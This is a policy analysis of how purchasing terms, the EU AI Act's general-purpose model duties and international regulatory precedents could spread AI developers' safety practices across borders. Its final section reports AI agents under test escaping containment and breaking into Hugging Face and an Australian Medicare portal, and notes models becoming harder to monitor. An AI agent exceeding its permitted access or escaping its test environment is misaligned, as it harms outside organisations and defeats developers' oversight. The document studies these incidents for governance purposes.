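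The requirement then extended to cloud providers that sold nothing to federal agencies, because defence contractors that keep certain sensitive information in the cloud must use a service that meets the middle level or its equivalent. A non-profit set up a similar scheme for state governments, and Texas created its own.

The US government's demands alone did not change the whole industry. Hundreds of services have FedRAMP authorisation, but many thousands of software companies have never sought it. SOC 2 became the general practice because many private buyers demanded it. Large providers such as Amazon and Microsoft also confined some of the government's conditions to special regions built for government customers, although they had ordinary American data centres authorised too.

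Like an ISO certificate, an authorisation has a limited scope. It covers the systems that deliver the service and hold the agency's data, so it may not protect a copy of a model's weights on a research server.

### What buyers ask of AI developers

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. Agencies must be able to test a system regularly, with data the vendor can't see, and contracts must describe the vendor's own testing. OMB also encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it replaces the old one.

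OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, implements a presidential order against "woke AI". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about training methods, bias tests and any changes made to comply with foreign regulation. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding model weights. The Department of Energy (2026) passed these instructions to its buyers in May. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Most frontier developers already publish system cards, and the requirement gives them a commercial reason to continue, but it does not specify which tests the cards must report.

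The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, spent 2026 writing a standard clause for language models. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), banned foreign AI components and gave agencies the right to test the model at any time with their own benchmarks. Contractors objected to its breadth, and a trade group, CGP (2026), complained that even the revised June version departed from normal commercial practice.

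The final clause, in force since 19 October, is narrower. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies only where a language model is a material feature of the purchase, and it weakens the neutrality principles to a requirement to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity. Contractors must keep government data separate, report security incidents within 72 hours and disclose changes made for foreign governments, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They must also vet subcontractors that handle the data, and The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that FedRAMP, audit or certification documents can serve as evidence. This makes an existing certificate more useful to any company that wants to supply a federal contractor.

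In Europe, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published voluntary model clauses that any public body can attach to a contract. The fuller version, for high-risk systems, follows the AI Act's requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight, and provides for audits. A town council that buys from a local software firm may get that firm to sign the clauses, but neither has much power over the frontier developer whose model the firm uses. OMB acknowledges the same difficulty with resellers, whose disclosures depend on the original developer's willingness to help.

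American states have their own purchasing rules. California asks bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer, and its agencies assess the risk before buying.

Large companies usually send developers a questionnaire to find out whether they will train on the customer's data, how long they keep it and who can see it. They also ask which certificates the developer holds, whether outsiders have tested the model by attacking it, and who pays if its output infringes copyright. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a standard AI questionnaire in 2025, and developers post many of their answers and reports online so that they don't have to rewrite them for each customer.

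| Terms | Model's behaviour | Buyer's data | Developer's testing, security and governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Performance standards, tests by the agency | No training without consent, easy transfer to another vendor | Description of the vendor's tests |
| M-26-04 | Truthfulness and neutrality | – | Model, system or data card; further details of training and bias tests if the agency asks |
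| GSA's final clause | Accuracy and objectivity, a summary of recorded steps | No training unless authorised, separation, deletion | Incident reports, vetting of subcontractors, changes made for foreign governments |
| EU clauses for high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness, human oversight | Rights over data sets | Risk and quality management, documentation, audits |
| Company questionnaires | Errors, bias, copyright | Training, storage, access | Certificates, outside attacks on the model, subcontractors |

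Buyers' terms on data are the most exact, because the buyer suffers if the developer breaks them. Developers have largely accepted these terms. Anthropic and OpenAI promise business customers not to train on their data by default, while individual users of their consumer apps generally have to opt out. Business customers got this protection as standard because they could bargain for it, and it didn't extend to consumers because developers can easily treat the two groups differently.

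Few of the many entries in the last column concern the practices that earlier sections classed as production. None of these terms specifically requires a developer to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, protect the model weights on its research servers or monitor how it uses its own models. An auditor working under the European clauses would examine the system the public body bought. Buyers ask about the developer's conduct mainly where it could affect their own data, legal position or work.

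### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began with a contract worth up to $200 million. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

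According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own and that AI surveillance threatens civil liberties. The Pentagon held that a private vendor should not dictate how the military operates, and that the military must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon's argument has force because voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and because an army has good reason to avoid a tool that might refuse an order during an operation. Anthropic's also has force, because a supplier may know better than its customer when a product is likely to fail, and because "lawful" gives limited protection where legislators have not yet dealt with a new technology.

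In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, and that the label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. Anthropic warned that it could lose billions of dollars, far more than the contract was worth. The department could instead have withdrawn its own orders and bought from another supplier, which is all an ordinary customer can do.

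The designation rested on two laws, and courts have disagreed about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as accepting that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She also pointed out that Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he called the company a threat.

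In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found no bad motive but held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority reasoned, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge did not think the law treats a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the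 government.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

GSA's March draft would have extended much the same demand to other agencies. It would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies, although vendors would not have had to retrain their models. Vendors would also have had to report changes that weakened certain safety guardrails. By June GSA had pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).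 Unlike Anthropic, which negotiated with the Pentagon alone, developers and contractors could oppose a draft clause together.

### When purchasing helps and when it hurts

The two limits that Anthropic kept restrict use, so they are closer to product standards than to process standards. The case is still relevant to process commitments because the limits mainly benefit people outside the contract. A buyer gains nothing directly from a limit that protects strangers, and loses something if the limit stops it from doing what it wants.

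Some process commitments inconvenience buyers more than others. Weight security hardly affects them, apart from its cost, and some of the measures that protect customers' data from theft also protect the weights. It is therefore a good candidate to spread through purchasing, provided that buyers ask about security across the whole company and not just in the service they use. Commitments to pause are more likely to conflict with buyers' needs. M-25-22 asks agencies to ensure that the components they need remain available for as long as necessary, and a developer that withdrew a model on safety grounds could leave an agency without a tool it relied on. Buyers with deadlines may also press for an early release, which leaves less time for testing.

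A developer can limit some concessions to one customer. Anthropic, for example, could relax a usage policy only for the Pentagon. But if a buyer persuaded a developer to shorten or improve the tests it runs before releasing a model, the change would affect everyone who used that model.

A developer's ability to refuse a buyer's conditions depends on how much the buyer wants its model. Judge Lin noted that the government kept discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with Anthropic while calling the company a risk. As with safety labels, buyers have more influence over a developer whose model has close substitutes, whether they want stricter or looser safeguards.

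Defence and intelligence agencies have perhaps the strongest reason of any customer to demand protection against theft, since a hostile state that stole the weights could study the model they depend on. M-25-22 and M-26-04 do not apply to national security systems, so the agencies would have to make such demands through other contracts. They are also the customers most likely to object to limits on use, and could well ask for stronger security and looser limits in the same negotiation.

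## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for every company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, whereas a purchasing condition binds one supplier to one customer. Many of the Act's conditions concern how the company trained, tested and secured the model. The Act counts a model as general-purpose if it can competently do many different tasks and other companies can build it into their own products. The models behind Claude and ChatGPT are examples.

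### Duties that begin with a sale

The rules apply once a provider places a model on the market. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the law, defines this as first making the model available in the Union, whether for payment or free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts offering a model through an online interface, a download, a cloud service or an app as placing it on the market. The provider's location makes no difference, so a developer that trains a model in Texas takes on European duties once customers in Lisbon can use it.

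Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on training and testing for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

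| Duty | Models covered | Could a customer detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | All, except some open-source models | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model | All, except some open-source models | Those companies could notice gaps |
| Copyright policy | All | Rarely |
| Public summary of training content | All | Only if it is missing |
| Notifying the Commission | Systemic risk | No |
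| Evaluation, including simulated attacks | Systemic risk | Perhaps the capability, but not the test |
| Assessing and reducing risks | Systemic risk | Some safeguards, such as filters |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | Systemic risk | No |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | Systemic risk | No |

Most of these are process standards by the detection test. Scharpf's steelmaker could ignore another country's process standards and still sell there, but the Act makes compliance a condition of sale, much as the American shrimp law did with turtle excluders.

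### Counting compute

The Act uses training compute to identify which models carry systemic risk before anyone has tested them. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23, to decide whether something is a general-purpose model.

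A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, takes about 10^23 operations. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on the same text, takes about 10^25 operations and crosses the higher threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold, or of learning that it will. If a provider plans a run of 5 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate over 100 days, the run will cross the threshold on day 20. But the provider will know this when it books the computers, so the two weeks could start before training does. The provider may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts that argument.

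These duties apply throughout a model's life. The copyright policy affects which texts the developer may collect. The risk assessment must cover dangers from development as well as use, and the security duty covers the computers that hold the model. After release, the provider must keep its documentation current and report serious incidents without undue delay. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

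The law states these obligations briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives providers specific measures for meeting them. One of the Code's three chapters covers safety and security. A company that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't has the same legal obligations but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### Copyright duties wherever training happened

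European law allows companies to copy published works for data mining unless the owner opts out by reserving that right. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. But a developer may copy the works in a country where the law doesn't recognize them.

Recital 106 in the Act's preamble applies the copyright duty to anyone who places a model on the Union market, wherever the copying took place. This is meant to keep competition fair by preventing providers from gaining an advantage in the EU from lower copyright standards elsewhere. Howse and Regan defended import rules on fishing methods in much the same way.

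The law firm Freshfields concludes that developers might have to respect European opt-outs globally, unless they keep the model out of the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* points out that the recital gives this global reach specifically to the duty to have a copyright policy, which is separate from the duty to publish a summary of training content.

The recital may be broader than the article itself. Copyright is territorial, meaning each country's law governs copying within its borders, and MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) describes a gap between that principle and the recital. Article 53 only requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. If that law doesn't govern copying in Texas, a developer could argue that its policy need not cover what it copied there. A recital can guide a court's reading of an article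 but doesn't create a duty by itself. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, though the Commission may enforce the broader reading in the meantime.

### A developer's four choices

Suppose the earlier hypothetical developer, with $10 billion in yearly sales, makes a fifth of them in the EU. At 40 cents of profit per dollar, it earns $800 million a year there and $3.2 billion elsewhere. It releases one new model a year. Complying with the Act costs it $80 million per model in extra tests, documents and security, and in a few lost European sales. Leaving out opted-out texts also makes the model slightly worse, which loses it 1% of its sales outside the EU, or $32 million in profit. A second training run would cost $500 million. (All these figures are invented.)

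| Choice | Compliance cost | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell one compliant model everywhere | $80 million | $32 million in profit lost elsewhere | $112 million |
| Train a second model for the rest of the world | $80 million | $500 million for the second run | $580 million |
| Sell one compliant model, three months later in the EU | $80 million | $32 million elsewhere, $100 million from the delay | $212 million |
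| Leave the EU | None | $800 million in lost profit | $800 million |

The cost of delay is based on the assumption that the developer loses half its European profit for the quarter while customers keep using the old model or switch to a rival. A developer whose documents were ready would have no reason to accept that loss. But if the documents were three months late, holding back the launch everywhere would cost $500 million on the same assumption, so the developer would launch elsewhere first. A slow procedure is therefore likely to lead even a developer that means to comply to delay its European launch.

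The earlier test, *c* × *Q* < *F*, also applies to the choice between one model and two. The car maker had to pay $200 for every clean car it sold in a lax market, but tests and security for an AI model cost about the same whether it has one customer or ten million, so *c* is zero for these duties. Once the developer has paid for them to enter the EU, it saves nothing by selling an untested or poorly secured model elsewhere. A cost paid once per model therefore favours worldwide compliance more strongly than a cost paid on each unit.

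In this example, only the copyright duty has a cost that grows with sales outside the EU. The developer would train a second model if using the compliant one reduced those sales by more than about 16%, or roughly $500 million of $3.2 billion. Sales might fall that much if opt-outs covered most good writing on a subject customers cared about.

A one-off cost may also lead small foreign developers to leave the EU. One that earned only $50 million a year there would lose money by spending $80 million to stay. The Act is therefore most likely to change the practice of developers that already sell a lot in Europe.

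A developer could also stay in the EU market and ignore the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is $300 million for this company. Ignoring the rules saves it $112 million a year, so the fine alone would deter it only if the yearly chance of paying the maximum exceeded 37%. If a breach also closed the EU market to it for a year, it would lose $1.1 billion, and a chance of just over 10% would be enough. The power to restrict sales is therefore probably a stronger deterrent than the power to fine.

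### Where Europe can still get something different

Even when a provider complies worldwide, customers outside the EU may not get the same protection as those inside it. Better security for a model's weights protects people in every country, and anyone can use the public summary of training content. But the technical documentation goes to the AI Office on request, and a regulator in Brazil has no right to it under the Act.

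Developers can also vary filters and other late additions by country, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers of access suggest. Or they can sell Europe an older model, which for now has the advantage of more time to comply. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, while newer models have to comply from the start.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says that some American companies redesigned only the services they offered in Europe after the EU regulated content moderation on large platforms. The cost comparison would predict this, because content moderation resembles a filter more than a training run.

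Companies that adapt a model rarely become providers themselves, because the Commission's guidelines treat them as providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the adapter would have to use more than 10^25 of its own, and even then it would have to document only its changes. The duties and their cost therefore stay mostly with the original developer. This favours the Brussels effect (the spread of EU rules abroad), because the original developer sells to every market.

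Refusing to sign the Code of Practice is a milder form of resistance than leaving the EU market. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported Meta's refusal in July 2025. Meta could still sell its models in the EU if it demonstrated compliance another way.

### What escapes the trigger

Production rules that apply only when a model is sold don't cover production that never leads to a sale. The Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before their release.

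This is hard to reconcile with duties that a developer can only perform early. A developer can't respect an opt-out after training on the text, and a notice to the Commission may be due before training begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the AI Office had promised to explain how the duties apply during development, but that its guidelines contain no significant explanation. Because a developer can't repair these omissions later, in practice it has to prepare during training, but only if it plans to sell in Europe.

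Whether the rules cover internal use is more disputed. The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* exempts a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it then says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. This could mean that the exemption doesn't apply to frontier models, or only that such models never get lighter treatment once they are on the market.

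Apollo Research argues that the Act covers much internal use because frontier developers usually build an internal model into a system, with tools and permissions, before their staff use it. Under recital 97, a model inside a system that its provider has put into service counts as placed on the market. Apollo Research is therefore not persuaded by the objection that, for models, the Act mentions only placing on the market, whereas for AI systems it also mentions putting them into service.

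That reading is weaker for models used only outside the EU, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as doing so "in the Union". A developer whose engineers use an unreleased model in Dublin might meet the definition, but one that uses it only in San Francisco probably wouldn't. The Act does cover foreign providers of AI systems if people in the EU use the output, and a lawyer might try to stretch this to code that an internal model wrote for a product sold in Europe. No court has ruled on either argument.

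If a provider never offers a model in the EU and nobody there uses its output, the Act does not govern how the company trained or secured it, even though theft of its weights or an accident during testing could still harm Europeans. Developers that publish weights are less able to avoid the Act this way, because making a model available for download in Europe counts as placing it on the market. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk.

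### The forecasts of 2022

While the Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* which parts of it would spread. They expected companies to follow EU rules elsewhere when the EU market was large, its rules were strict and competently made, customers would accept some extra cost, and a separate version was expensive. They gave particular weight to "early forking", which means changing something fundamental early in development and then maintaining two versions; a second training run is an extreme case.

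Their forecasts mostly concerned high-risk systems, which they estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The proposal had no specific rules for foundation models, their term for general-purpose models.

| Part of the proposal | Chance that companies apply it outside the EU | What one can check by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Particularly likely | Nothing yet, because the rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
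| Medical devices, certain legal software, some systems for managing workers or sorting people by biometric data | Particularly likely | Nothing yet, for the same reason |
| Credit scoring and many government uses | Less likely | Nothing yet, for the same reason |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | Modest | Whether companies also show labels abroad, since the EU duty began in August 2026 |
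| Prohibited uses | Small | Little, since Siegmann and Anderljung expected most of any effect to come through changing norms |
| Foundation models | Possible | Whether developers test, document and secure their models to EU standards everywhere |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, so the main forecasts can't be tested yet. Siegmann and Anderljung correctly raised the possibility that lawmakers would add rules for general-purpose models, which then took effect before the high-risk ones. By their reasoning, the general-purpose rules should spread well, because they apply to a few large companies that sell worldwide and a separate version would require early forking, or splitting off early in development.

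They also predicted that other governments would copy parts of the Act, most likely those that trade heavily with the EU. They thought China was more likely to do so than the United States because it had often adopted laws inspired by European ones, but they doubted it would protect individuals from the state's own use of AI. They didn't expect American legislation to be stricter than the EU's, though they thought California's rules might influence federal ones. Several American states have since passed laws on frontier models.

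### Companies that cite the Act

Some early evidence comes from a 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis, reported by The Brussels Times, of disclosures by almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of the companies that cited the Act were headquartered outside the EU, most commonly in the United States.

The figure shows that companies abroad pay attention to the law, which is a weaker result than a Brussels effect. The Act binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so a company in Chicago may cite the Act because it has to comply there, while following different practices at home. "Nearly half" is also a share of the companies that cite the Act, so it would mean about 100 foreign companies if 200 of the 3,000 cited it, and about 1,000 if 2,000 did. Most of the world's companies use AI without training frontier models, so the data provide little evidence about the duties in Articles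 53 and 55.

A better test would compare a developer's practice across markets. Researchers could check whether the developer publishes a training summary for models it doesn't sell in Europe, or whether models that launch first in the United States go through the same evaluations before that launch. The article similarly argues that mentions in company policies matter less than whether people can challenge harmful outcomes.

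### What a copy of the Act would carry

If the Act spreads, its weaknesses may spread with it. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) traces these weaknesses to the EU's limited powers. The EU has no general power to legislate in order to protect fundamental rights, but it can harmonise rules for its single market. Lawmakers therefore wrote the Act as product safety law, under which a product must meet technical requirements before it goes on sale.

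Product safety law usually measures risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. This works for hazards like exploding batteries, but Almada and Radu argue that it works poorly for rights, because some harms to rights are hard to measure and others build up from many small harms. A program that wrongly rejects a job applicant does limited harm each time, but if most employers buy the same program, some people may find no work at all. The Act's requirements are also abstract, so providers and private standards bodies decide much of what they mean.

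A country that copies the Act would import these gaps, even though it might have the power, which the EU lacks, to protect rights directly. Almada and Radu also fear that the EU's influence over a treaty on AI and human rights, then under negotiation at the Council of Europe, would turn the treaty into another copy of the Act. The EU could therefore spread its legal model while weakening the values the model was meant to promote.

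Their criticism is mainly about high-risk systems. The duties for the most advanced general-purpose models depend more on the provider's own risk assessment than on fixed technical requirements. Theft of model weights or a major cyberattack is at least a definable event, but nobody has good data on how likely such events are, so providers have a lot of freedom in their estimates. Countries that copied the duties without an office able to question those estimates would gain little beyond paperwork.

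### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained powers to enforce the general-purpose duties on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also restrict a model's access to the market. In the duties' first year, the AI Office treated companies that had signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all of it.

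The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

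Accounts differ on how binding the requests are. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding in general, but explains that for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered and can be fined only if its reply is false or misleading. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". A model provider that ignored one would still take a risk, because Article 53 requires it to cooperate and the Commission can conduct its own evaluation if the reply is inadequate.

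In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has a basis for asking how the companies assess and control risk because both sell models in the EU, although several of the questions concern conduct during testing, which the Act's research exclusion might seem to cover.

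Asking questions is still some way from imposing penalties. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The AI Office has meanwhile opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

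## Harm from AI training and internal use, before any product is sold

Even a law like the AI Act gives a government little say over a foreign developer that sells nothing in its territory. This seems reasonable in most industries, where production does little harm to people in other countries. A factory's neighbours breathe its smoke, but they also get its jobs and taxes, and they can vote for stricter limits if they think the harm outweighs those benefits.

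People who live near a polluting factory can sometimes get it to pollute less even where the law is weak. Vogel and Kagan cite David Wheeler of the World Bank, who found that poor communities often put pressure on polluting firms without much help from government. He also found that the air in major cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States had improved significantly as their economies opened up. Much industrial pollution mainly harms people nearby, although some travels further, as when sulphur from a power station falls as acid rain in the next country.

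Training and internal use of frontier AI can cause harm far from the developer. Developers now test their models as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for example by searching websites or running programs. An agent that gets onto the internet can reach a computer on another continent as easily as a nearby one.

### Who bore the harm in 2026

In July, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models gained access to internal datasets and credentials, and that OpenAI had not released one of the two models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that GPT-5.6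 Sol also took part and that the models stole no customer data. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, but the breach happened during OpenAI's own testing.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had seen models escape their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Constantin also notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed.

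On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

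The Medicare breach is a clearer counterexample to the premise about neighbours than the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face is an American company, so its staff could at least ask their own legislators to regulate OpenAI, but Australians have no vote where OpenAI trains its models. A product standard wouldn't have protected Australians either, because the internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains.

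By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, but the company told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government sites.

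The figure of 100 includes only organisations that OpenAI identified and informed, and the company was still searching its records. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Australian agency might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI hadn't emailed it. This kind of harm can be harder for outsiders to detect than smoke from a factory.

Someone who stole a model's weights could also use them to harm people in other countries, even if the developer had never sold the model. Developers have some reason to prevent theft, because they don't want competitors to have their models. But they don't bear all the losses of a thief's victims, so they will probably spend less on security than those victims would like.

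### Bank capital and money laundering

Financial regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades. A failing bank can bring down foreign banks that lent to it, and a bank that hides drug money helps criminals in places where it has no branches. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) explains why some rules against such harms spread more easily than others.

Simmons starts with a dominant regulator, usually the United States, that adopts a rule for its own reasons and won't drop it whatever other countries do. She then asks whether other countries gain by copying the rule, and whether the dominant country suffers if they don't. Her expectations are as follows:

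| | Lax rules abroad hurt the dominant country | Lax rules abroad do it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries gain by copying | Markets spread the rule, and an international body gives advice (bank capital) | Markets spread the rule with little help (accounting rules for companies that sell shares to the public) |
| Other countries don't gain by copying | The dominant country applies political pressure, often through an international body (money laundering) | The rule probably doesn't spread |

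Capital rules require banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. After a crisis among American savings banks in the 1980s, American and British regulators agreed on a common approach. Central bankers from the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, adopted it with changes in December 1987. Many other countries followed, though they didn't have to, because international banks would otherwise have considered their banks riskier to deal with. By 1994 all 129 countries in one survey had capital requirements, and 92% reported using a method like the Group of Ten's. Simmons acknowledges that the figures may be exaggerated and that it was not yet clear how well countries would apply the rules.

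Capital requirements regulate how a bank is run, so they resemble a process standard. They spread through markets because banks stood to lose money if another bank they dealt with was weak.

Rules against money laundering gave other countries no such advantage. Banking secrecy brought business to Switzerland and Liechtenstein, and the fewer countries that offered it, the more each could charge. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated money laundering as a crime. Two years later Congress told the Treasury to negotiate with other governments so that foreign banks would record cash deposits above $10,000. It also let the president deny banks that refused access to the American payments system. The threat achieved little, partly because officials feared retaliation and thought banks might build an alternative system.

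In 1989 rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). It issued 40 recommendations on money laundering the next year, and its members review one another's laws. Penalties for members range from a critical letter to expulsion. The FATF also publishes a list of countries with seriously inadequate laws and urges banks to avoid doing business there. Turkey, for several years the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, changed its laws under this pressure. When Simmons wrote, progress elsewhere had been slow and far from complete.

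### Where AI training fits

Strict rules on AI training resemble the rules on money laundering more than those on bank capital. If a country makes its developers document and secure every training run, it slows them down and gives developers in other countries more time, while customers abroad can't see the difference in the finished model. Simmons mentions economic sanctions as a case where people can gain by ignoring a rule, because traders who defy the sanctions can earn more. Similarly, if one developer pauses training, a competitor that keeps training can use the time to catch up.

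An escaped agent can damage anyone with a website, including companies that never bought from its developer. Customers might avoid a careless developer, much as banks avoid a weak bank, but that wouldn't protect them from this harm. Weight security is a partial exception, because a government that wants its developers to stay ahead has a reason to make them guard their models, whatever other countries do.

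Lax standards abroad would also hurt the leading country. An agent that escaped from a foreign laboratory could break into American systems, just as OpenAI's broke into an Australian one. Simmons's framework therefore predicts that standards would spread through political pressure rather than through markets. She expects the dominant country to deal directly with the sources of harm if they are few and stable, and to use an international body if the activity can easily move. Few countries have frontier developers, so direct talks might be enough for now. If developers began moving their training runs to whichever country had the weakest rules, the case for an international body like the FATF would be stronger.

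The comparison fails, however, because the United States already had a strict law against money laundering and wanted other countries to match it, whereas it has no comparable federal rule for AI training. Australia has suffered harm and may want stricter rules, but it has far less influence over AI than the United States has over banking. Simmons's framework gives little guidance on what happens when the dominant country is the source of the harm.

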